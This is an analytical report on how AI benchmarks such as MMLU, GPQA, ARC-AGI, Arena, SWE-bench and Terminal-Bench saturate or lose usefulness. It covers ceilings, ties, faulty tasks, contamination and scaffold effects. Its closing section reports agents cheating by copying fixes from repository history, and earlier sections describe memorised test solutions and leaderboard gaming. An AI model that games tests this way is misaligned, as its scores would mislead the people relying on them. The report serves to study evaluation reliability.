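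| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 39% | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra) | July 2025 (20) | Winter 2025–26 (25–27) | Not by autumn 2026 |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 72.6% | 91.6% (Claude Opus 5) | Jan to Nov 2025 (7–17) | About Jan 2026 (19) | Only some developers |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | 8.3% | 65.0% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1) | Spring 2026 (15) or not yet | Autumn 2026 (about 21), perhaps only stagnation | Not by autumn 2026 |

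Some of these dates are more certain than others. GPT-4 clearly passed 90% of MMLU's ceiling. xAI's Grok 4 passed 90% of GPQA Diamond's ceiling in July 2025, if that ceiling is 95%. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of MMLU-Pro's ceiling, so the range for it runs from just above today's best score, the lowest plausible value, to 100%. For Humanity's Last Exam, the earlier date assumes a ceiling of 70%.

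End point (b) is hard to apply to GPQA Diamond because the test is so small. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* page lists six models from three developers with scores between 93.2% and 94.4%, dated December 2025 to April 2026. At that level, a difference between two models has to be nearly 5 points to be significant. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were already too close to separate in summer 2025, when they were 2.5 points apart on Vals AI's list. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA scores at about 2 to 3 points, and found no significant difference between those scores and the ones developers reported for their top models. The developers are therefore probably reporting their scores honestly, but small gaps between those scores are weak evidence that one model is better.

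The date for MMLU-Pro in column (b) is when Artificial Analysis removed it from its combined index, which reflects a tester's judgement, not a statistical result. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its methodology page from October 2026, Artificial Analysis also lists GPQA Diamond and the full Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests. It now uses a 1,000-question subset of Humanity's Last Exam called HLE-Diamond, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. A well-chosen subset may extend an exam's useful life, as GPQA Diamond did for GPQA.

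On MMLU, at least 25 months passed between (a) and (c), longer than GPQA Diamond took to reach (a) in the first place.

### What developers leave out of their reports

OpenAI still reported an MMLU score for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, but its tables for GPT-6 Astra have no row for MMLU or MMLU-Pro. The survey of Indian models found no MMLU scores for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max.

Smaller developers still use MMLU, and their results show how a saturated test can make models look closer than they are. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scores 90.6% on MMLU, less than 3 points below the best published score, but it scores only 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 64.7% for Claude Opus 5.

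A missing score isn't always a sign of saturation, as the same survey shows. Anthropic published no results for Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark on which the best surveyed model scored 73%, or on two other programming tests. Those tests still had room for higher scores, and Claude Opus 5 was clearly good at programming, since it had the highest score in the survey on SWE-bench Pro. It is unclear from the survey whether Anthropic didn't run the tests or ran them and didn't publish the results.

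Developers also report scores on saturated tests. OpenAI gives GPQA Diamond scores for GPT-6 Astra and five rivals, all between 92.6% and 96.0%, although Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. According to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic also considers the test saturated but still reported a score of 94%. MMLU has probably saturated, since its scores cluster just below a known ceiling. Its absence from launch pages adds little evidence.

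### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download, started the Open LLM Leaderboard in spring 2023. Developers of open models were publishing scores measured in different ways, and the leaderboard ran the same tests on every model. By the end of that year, it averaged scores from six benchmarks, including MMLU.

Different scoring programs can give the same model very different MMLU scores. In June 2023 Hugging Face compared three programs and found that Meta's LLaMA-65B got about 64% with two of them and 49% with the third. The programs differed in what they counted as the model's answer. A program could compare the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, for example, or to the full text of each option. This 15-point difference is far larger than most gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

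In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six benchmarks on its leaderboard, saying that the tests had become too easy, some models showed signs of contamination, and some of the benchmarks contained errors. The second version used MMLU-Pro, GPQA and four other harder tests. It also rescaled the scores so that random guessing scores zero. On a four-option test, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%, because 40% is a fifth of the way from 25% to 100%.

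The second version lasted about nine months, compared with a little over a year for the first. Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in March 2025, after evaluating more than 13,000 models. Clémentine Fourrier, who helped run it, explained that it was becoming obsolete as models' abilities changed and might encourage people to improve their models in ways that no longer mattered.

Saturation explains the first replacement fairly well, but not the closure. The best model on the second version averaged only about 52% after rescaling, so there was plenty of room for improvement. By the time of the closure, reasoning models and agents had arrived, and people wanted to compare things that the six tests didn't measure.

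### Arena and ratings without a ceiling

Arena ranks models by users' votes instead of scoring them against an answer key. A research group at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it as Chatbot Arena in May 2023, and it has since become a company. A user types any request, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. Because the requests aren't fixed, Arena isn't strictly a benchmark, but developers have advertised its rankings as much as any exam score.

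The votes become ratings through a formula that chess players also use. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, a 64% chance with a 100-point lead, and a 51.4% chance with a 10-point lead. Arena fits its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, choosing those that make the recorded votes most likely. Two models can be compared even if they have never been matched directly, as long as both have been matched against other models.

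This formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would change no prediction. Ratings therefore have no upper limit. A new model that beats the current leader 64% of the time gets a rating 100 points higher, and a later model can do the same again. An exam can't measure further improvement once a model answers every question correctly, but voters can always pick the better of two answers or call a tie.

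Although Arena can't saturate, it can stagnate when ratings bunch together at the top. If two models both answer everyday requests well, voters will split almost evenly between them, even if one is better at harder problems. Detecting a 50-point lead from head-to-head votes alone takes about 185 votes, but a 10-point lead takes about 4,600 and a 5-point lead about 18,500. With 5,000 such votes, the margin of error on the lead is nearly 10 points either way, so several models can easily share first place.

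(Overlapping intervals are a slightly too cautious sign of a tie. If two independent ratings each have a margin of 7 points and differ by 11, the intervals overlap, but the margin on the difference is about 10, so the lead is probably real.)

It is less clear what Arena's ratings measure. El Filali and Bedar note that voters may favour long or confident answers over accurate ones. Since 2024, Arena has tried to correct the ratings statistically for length and formatting, but this can't ensure that voters check facts.

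A more damaging criticism came in April 2025, when *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open models together received about 30%. In its experiment, training on Arena data roughly doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related set of fixed prompts.

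Arena replied that any developer could test versions before release, that it published a score only for the model the developer released, and that the paper had undercounted open models. It also objected that ArenaHard, where an AI model judges the answers, is not the same as Arena.

Picking the best of 27 versions can inflate a model's rating by chance. If all 27 are equally good and each gets 3,000 votes, their ratings will have a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest will on average be about two standard errors, or 13 points, too high. That is enough to change the order at the top. This advantage fades if Arena collects new votes after release, so its reply is good on the purely statistical point.

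But some versions please voters more than others. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on Arena for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The version released for download later ranked around 32nd. Arena changed its rules, saying that Meta hadn't followed the policy as intended. New votes correct a rating that was high by luck, but a developer that has tested 27 versions still benefits from what it learned about voters' tastes.

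## ARC-AGI: three versions by the same designers

MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam came from different groups and tested different things, so it is hard to say why one lasted longer than another. The ARC-AGI series comes closer to a controlled comparison. The AI researcher François Chollet designed all three versions, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, built the later two. All three are meant to test how well a system can learn something new, using puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. The best models took 73 months to reach 90% on the first version, 16 on the second and 6 on the third. Faster progress probably explains only part of this fall, and the third figure depends heavily on the software around the model.

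### Grid puzzles, then games

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, from November 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. In the invented example below, 0 is black, 1 is blue, 2 is red, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 010 / 000 / 000 | 010 / 010 / 010 |
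| Example 2 | 000 / 200 / 000 | 000 / 222 / 000 |
| Test | 200 / 001 / 000 | ? |

A blue cell extends to the bottom edge and a red cell extends to the right edge, so the answer is 222 / 001 / 001. Every cell has to be correct. Real grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours, and each task has its own rule.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but combines several rules in one task. In a harder version of the example, the two lines might cross, and the colour of a corner cell might determine which line goes on top. People take about 30 seconds on an average task from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

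ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. A player might press a key, see a square move, discover that it can push other squares, and find that the level ends when one of them fills a gap. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Most games take people a few minutes.

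The games also need a different scoring rule. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. A model gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. Using fewer actions than the baseline earns nothing extra, so two models can both score 100% even if one takes fewer actions than the other.

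ARC Prize gives the human score as 100% for all three versions, but this doesn't mean that a typical person solves every task. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks, and together they solved all of them. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that crowd-workers in an independent study averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks. For the second version, about nine or ten people tried each task, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them solved it within two attempts.

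### Scores and end points

Each version has public tasks, a semi-private set that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and a private set for contest entries that run offline. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's contest, notes that the semi-private tasks have some risk of leaking because they have passed through companies' servers. Scores are higher on ARC-AGI-3's public games because ARC Prize made those games easier. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones.

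The scores below are for the semi-private sets, except GPT-3's, which predates them. Most of the latest ones come from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scores of leading models | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | Below 10% | About 0.5% |
| First above 50% | Late 2024 | December 2025 | September 2026 |
| Best by November 2026 | 98.5% (ten entries tied) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 100% (GPT-6.2), or 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) in the Standard set-up |

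Ten entries with identical scores suggest that the ceiling of ARC-AGI-1 is about 98.5%, perhaps because one or two tasks are faulty or ambiguous. Nobody seems to have shown a ceiling below 100% for the other two versions.

The next table gives the end points, with months since release in brackets.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 90% of the ceiling, without contest limits | December 2025 (73) | July 2026 (16) | September 2026 (6), or not yet in the Standard set-up |
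| (a) within contest limits | Not by the end of its last contest in 2024 | December 2026 (21) | Not yet |
| (b) Leaders tied | By July 2026 (80) | July 2026 (16) | October 2026 (7), or not yet in the Standard set-up |
| (c) Reporting stops | Not by November 2026 | Not by November 2026 | Not by November 2026 |

A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, about one task short of the threshold for (a). One or two more correct answers would have shortened the benchmark's useful life from 73 months to 61.

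The first two versions seem to have stopped distinguishing the leading models at about the same time, although they were released more than five years apart. In July 2026, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 were within 1 point of each other on ARC-AGI-1 and within 3.3 points on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks, so a gap between two models that score around 92% has to be about 7 points to be significant. GPT-6.2 currently leads Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by two tasks.

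End point (c) says little here because ARC Prize runs the tests itself, and it still runs all three versions on many new models.

### How spending limits change the date

In December 2024, ARC-AGI-1 was either nearly solved or only about half solved, depending on the computing budget. The o3 preview scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The larger run cost roughly $4,500 per task, mainly because the model attempted each task many times. ARC Prize (2024) reported a best score of 55.5% in that year's contest, where entries had to run on modest hardware without internet access.

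The cost then fell quickly. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% a year later for about $12 per task. Around June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.5% for 91 cents, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. A limit of $1 per task would have extended the life of ARC-AGI-1 by at most about six months.

The contest limits delayed saturation of ARC-AGI-2 by about five months. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page describes a contest budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or 42 cents each. In December 2025 the contest record on the private set was 24%, at 20 cents per task, while a system from the company Poetiq had just reached 54% on the semi-private set without those limits. A year later, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen had won the contest with 91.25% and that four teams had passed 85%. GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% in July 2026. The true delay may be shorter,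 since ARC Prize announces final private scores only once a year.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the contest entries that caught up so quickly. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, running for twelve hours on four graphics processors. The entry used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters. To fit it on this hardware, the team removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. Several copies then wrote and tested programs for each puzzle. The contest therefore measures people's skill at compressing good open models as well as at solving the puzzles.

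ARC-AGI-3 has not yet been solved under contest limits. The winning entry scored 72.56% on the private games, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. GPT-6 Astra's best run in September cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games.

Spending more doesn't always produce a better score on these games, though. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the Standard set-up, the model scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest reasoning effort, but only 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort. At the highest effort it needed fewer moves, which saved more money than it spent on the extra reasoning.

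### The same model at 63% and 99.9%

The biggest uncertainty about how long ARC-AGI-3 will stay useful is the harness, the software that connects a model to a game. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none.

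OpenAI had raised the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), arguing that the official test gave a misleading picture of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a single set-up for everyone keeps the comparison fair. Since September, ARC Prize has published both kinds of score.

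Customers can use the features in the adapter, so a test without them understates what the product can do. But with adapters, a difference between two scores may come from the companies' software. The choice of set-up also changes which model comes first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with an adapter, at 100%, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard set-up, with 81.2% against 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. With 55 games, Claude's lead over Gemini is clearly real, but its 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra could be chance.

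Comparing scores across the two set-ups exaggerates the speed of progress. The same column of ARC Prize's results page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the first is a Standard score and the second used an adapter. OpenAI's best Standard score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in those eight weeks, which is still a large gain.

### How much of the fall comes from faster progress?

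The useful life measured to (a) fell by a factor of twelve between the first version and the third. If a benchmark takes a year to build, the formula for useful life gives a fall of less than a factor of three when the doubling time drops from 7 months to 3.6 months.

Most of the difference between the first two versions, 73 months against 16, comes from the years when ARC-AGI-1 was too hard for language models. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only about 5% in 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the breakthrough to models that reason at length before answering, and notes that models without this ability still did badly on the first version in March 2026. The two versions differ much less in the time between the first language model to score above 10% and the first to score above 90%, which was about a year and a half on ARC-AGI-1 and about a year on ARC-AGI-2.

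On ARC-AGI-3, the same rise took less than eight weeks with an adapter. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon would have grown by only about half a doubling in that time, far short of the 7.4 that the formula requires, so this growth can't explain the jump. A new model and a better harness arrived almost together, and older models may already have been capable of much more than their official scores suggested. In July, Zeng and colleagues reported 99% on the public games, using a harness in which Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 wrote each game's rules as a program and tested them. The public games are easier, and the team reran low-scoring games on the stronger model and kept the better result, but Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% in ARC Prize's own test on the semi-private games.

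Developers also paid more attention to the series over time. The first contest, in 2020, had a $20,000 prize pool and 913 teams. The 2024 contest offered over $1 million, and at least seven well-funded startups changed their priorities to work on the puzzles. The two contests in 2026 drew 8,466 teams.

Extra attention to a benchmark can have much the same effect as contamination. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the correct solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt gave no colour code and didn't mention ARC. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data in training, but it doesn't show how much this raised its score.

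How long a task takes people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for models across these formats. When o3 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people nearly two hours, leading models still failed more than 90% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which take people five minutes. The doubling time METR measured on mostly software tasks may therefore be the wrong one for the ARC-AGI series.

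ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in the first quarter of 2027. That will be at least four months after GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter. Until the release, the Standard set-up and the contest have the most room left in the series to compare systems.

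## SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench: software tasks for agents

The tasks in SWE-bench come from repairs that programmers had already made to real software. Terminal-Bench, which came later, tests agents working at a command line. Both became main benchmarks for AI agents. Their scores depend heavily on the automatic tests and on the software around the model, so a score can rise or stall for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. Faulty tasks and contamination also shortened the useful life of some versions. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when the best score was only about 81%.

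### How a bug report becomes a test

Open-source programmers keep their code in public repositories, mostly on GitHub. Users report bugs there as "issues", and the programmer who fixes one usually submits the change with tests that check it. SWE-bench, released in October 2023, consists of 2,294 of these fixed issues from 12 Python repositories.

The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, then edits the code without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the scoring. Some of the hidden tests failed before the human fix and passed afterwards, so they check that the bug is gone. Others passed before and after, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent has to pass all of them, so a partial fix scores zero.

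This works well when the issue describes everything that the tests check. For example, one issue reported that a function in SymPy, an algebra library, crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on that input and checks the result, so any working fix passes.

Another issue was about a setting called "copy" that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored. The programmers discussed this and decided to phase the setting out, with a warning to users. The hidden test checks for the exact text of that warning, which the issue doesn't mention, so an agent that simply makes the setting work fails the task.

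The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved about 2% of the tasks. By August 2024 the best agents solved 20%.

### Choosing the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI suspected that many SWE-bench tasks were unfair or impossible, and worked with the benchmark's creators to filter them. They had 93 Python developers check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject good solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure, or reported another serious problem.

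This strict rule removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. To choose the final 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a programmer more than an hour, then filled the remaining places at random. Even so, only 45 of the 500 take more than an hour, and 196 take less than 15 minutes.

GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. On METR's success curve, that difference corresponds to 1.6 doublings of the time horizon, or about seven months of progress at 131 days per doubling, even though the model was the same. The score rose partly because the new set had easier tasks. But GPT-4o and its tools also did better on tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the filter had removed many impossible ones.

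### From 33% to 95.5%

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose to 74.9% by August 2025 and 80.9% by February 2026. Anthropic later reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview that spring and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June (R&D World, 2026). The rise from 33.2% to above 90% took about 20 months. The success curve predicts nearly 21 months at 131 days per doubling, but the rise was much less steady than the formula assumes.

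In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose by only 6 points. On the success curve, this is about 0.6 doublings, compared with the 1.4 expected from METR's trend. Mythos Preview then gained 13 points within a few months, although models had seemed to have solved nearly everything that could be solved.

OpenAI had meanwhile investigated the slowdown by auditing 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

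In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the issue didn't specify. One test looks for a function named get_annotation, a name the original programmer made up, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't describe. One issue describes a single bug, but the programmer had fixed three, and the tests cover all three.

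OpenAI picked 138 tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% share of faulty tasks among them doesn't apply to the other 362. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, still well above the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI estimated earlier.

OpenAI also checked for contamination, which was likely because developers train models on public code. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact line numbers of one fix when given little more than the task's ID, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks. The results are good evidence that some of the tasks were in the models' training data. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks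 each model could reproduce, so it is unclear how many points contamination added to their scores.

Memorization helps most when the tests require something that the issue doesn't mention. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests need a new parameter called edit_only. During the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

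If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But Mythos 5 failed only about 22 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the faulty ones. It may have worked out the missing details from the surrounding code, or it may have seen the original fixes. The scores don't show which, so the jump from 81% to 94% probably overstates how much better the models had become at programming. The slowdown before that jump may also have understated their progress, since a model can get better at fixing bugs and still fail a test that checks for the wrong name.

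OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same, but Anthropic continued to report it. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI had designed this benchmark, described in *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), to be harder and to reduce contamination. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The 731 public tasks and 858 held-out ones come from projects whose licences make it legally risky for companies to train on the code. The other 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups.

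Deng and colleagues left out fixes of ten lines or fewer. The average solution in their benchmark changes 107 lines in four files, while 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two lines. To make the tests fairer, they added written requirements to each issue, including the names of any functions that the tests use.

The best model solved only 17.8% of the private startup tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of company code, but a lack of contamination would also lower the score.

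The best score on the public tasks had risen to 80.3% by June 2026. OpenAI says it rose from 23.3% in eight months, but the table in the paper by Deng and colleagues already has a top score of 43.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of starting score greatly affects the apparent speed of progress. On METR's success curve, reaching 80.3% in eight months implies a doubling time of a little under two months if the starting score was 23.3%, and about three months if it was 43.6%.

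In July 2026, less than five months after recommending Pro, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. A separate review, in which five engineers checked each flagged task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken.

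The ceiling is still above 70%, since Mythos 5 had already scored 80.3%. Some faults make tasks easier. The engineers thought the tests for 9.4% of the tasks checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. Models may also pass some unfair tests by guessing correctly. The share of faulty tasks is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling on both Verified and Pro.

### Terminal-Bench

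Terminal-Bench tests a wider range of computer work than SWE-bench. Each task puts an agent in an isolated environment with a command line, where it might have to configure a network, analyse data or deal with a security vulnerability. Tests then check the result. Stanford University and the Laude Institute led the first release. The table shows the versions so far.

| Version | Released | Tasks | First top score | Latest top score |
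|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | 52% (after five weeks) | – |
| 2.0 | Nov 2025 | 89 | Below 65% | 82.0% (Codex) |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89, of which 28 repaired | 83.4% (GPT-5.5) | 88.0% (Mythos 5) |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74, a new set | 34.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42.7% (Claude Opus 5) |
| 4.0 | Aug 2026 | 66 of the same 74 | 53.9% (Claude Opus 5) | 64.8% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The dates and task counts come mainly from *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project. The early limit for version 2.0 comes from the paper *Terminal-Bench*, and that version's latest score comes from Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2*. According to the Terminal-Bench website, the version to run now is 4.1.

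Version 2.1 fixed faults similar to those in SWE-bench. In one task, the instructions specified one dialect of SQL for a database query, but the tests required another. Terminal-Bench (2026) also lists nine tasks that had changed because they relied on outside software, and eight that allowed too little time or computing power for some valid approaches. After the repairs, every task was solved by at least one agent.

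By September 2026, the top five entries on Terminal-Bench 2.1 scored between 85.8% and 87.4%, according to Harbor, the platform that hosts the leaderboard. Their margins of error were 1.4 to 1.9 points, so the order of the five was mostly noise. In July, the Terminal-Bench team had said it was releasing version 3.0 because many tasks had become too easy. The new tasks separated the leaders better. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on 3.0.

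The next table dates the end points for the three tests with the most complete records, with months since release in brackets.

| Benchmark | Released | (a) 90% of the ceiling | (b) Leaders tied | (c) Developers stop reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | Spring 2026 (20) | June 2026 (22), but only three Anthropic models | Feb 2026 (18) for OpenAI, not by June 2026 for Anthropic |
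| SWE-bench Pro | Sept 2025 | June 2026 (9) if the ceiling is below 89% | June 2026 (9), but only three Anthropic models | July 2026 (10) for OpenAI |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | Nov 2025 | Just missed by Sept 2026 | Sept 2026 (10) | Not by Sept 2026 |

The dates for (b) are doubtful for the two SWE-bench versions. In June, Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Mythos Preview scored too close together to separate, but all three were well ahead of Opus 4.8 on both tests and of GPT-5.5 on Pro. The benchmarks were therefore still useful for comparing Anthropic's models with at least some rivals.

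Unlike on MMLU, OpenAI reached (c) on Verified before any model had reached (a), because it no longer trusted the scores. When a benchmark's useful life ends this way, its length is weak evidence of how fast models were improving. Faster progress may have contributed indirectly, since faults in a benchmark matter more once the best models have solved most of the sound tasks.

### Do new versions preserve comparisons?

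Raw scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench aren't comparable. Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0 in the same summer. Version 2.1 was a smaller revision, but its repairs still raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 12.1 points, about as much as some new models gain over their predecessors.

Rankings change less. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1 and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. People who used version 2.0 to choose between agents would mostly have made the same choice with 2.1.

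The move from version 3.0 to 4.0 had a larger effect at the top of the leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 scored almost the same on 3.0 (34.4% and 33.8%), but on 4.0 Fable 5 scored 44.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 37.3%. For 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave agents up to eight hours for every task. Even if Fable 5 had failed all eight removed tasks, their removal would explain at most 4 of the nearly 11 points it gained. The rest must come from the repairs, the longer time limit, different model settings or chance.

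The team's version numbers show whether old results are still valid. If the first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, testers have to run the agents again. If only the second number changes, they can keep the agents' work and regrade it with the corrected tests. If only the third number changes, the old scores stand.

Older models can still be compared with newer ones on a new version if someone reruns them on it. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 4.0 includes 23 models, but the oldest, Opus 4.8, came out in May 2026, only about four months before the newest. Comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with a model from 2025 would therefore require using models with scores on both an old and a new version as a link. This method is reasonably good for ranking models but less reliable for measuring the gaps between them, because the two versions contain different tasks.

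Frequent new versions also make it hard to say how long Terminal-Bench has lasted. The intervals between releases shrank from about six months to about one, but this is not strong evidence of shorter useful lives, because versions 2.1 and 4.0 were mainly repairs. Only version 3.0 was clearly a response to saturation, and it came eight months after 2.0. If all versions are counted as one series, Terminal-Bench has been in use since May 2025.

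### How the scaffold changes the score

The harness, which software researchers usually call a scaffold, gives the model its tools and controls what the model sees after each step. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, depending on the scaffold. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose so much that it retested its key models and stopped showing the old results by default.

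Scaffolds can also change how models compare. On one Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Pro are practically tied, at 74.6% and 74.4%, when both use the Terminal-Bench team's scaffold, Terminus 2. When each uses its own company's scaffold, Opus 4.8 leads 78.9% to 66.3%.

Buchanan and colleagues found that switching an OpenAI model from the company's Codex scaffold to Terminus 2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points. A longer time limit for each task closed the gap. Terminus 2 was apparently slower, and the model ran out of time on tasks it could do.

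Some comparisons hold up across scaffolds. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used data from eight agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, to test whether an agent's results on a subset of tasks could predict its overall score when its scaffold was missing from the data used to choose the subset. The best methods ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly but predicted the scores themselves much less accurately. These rankings are of complete agents, each made up of a model and a scaffold, so they don't show how the models alone compare.

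### Cheating

Agents can sometimes copy the answer instead of working it out, for example when a repository's history includes the later fix. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes everything after the date of the issue and blocks internet access. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper on a science model, likewise changed the official set-up of SWE-bench Pro so that agents couldn't read the solutions in the history.

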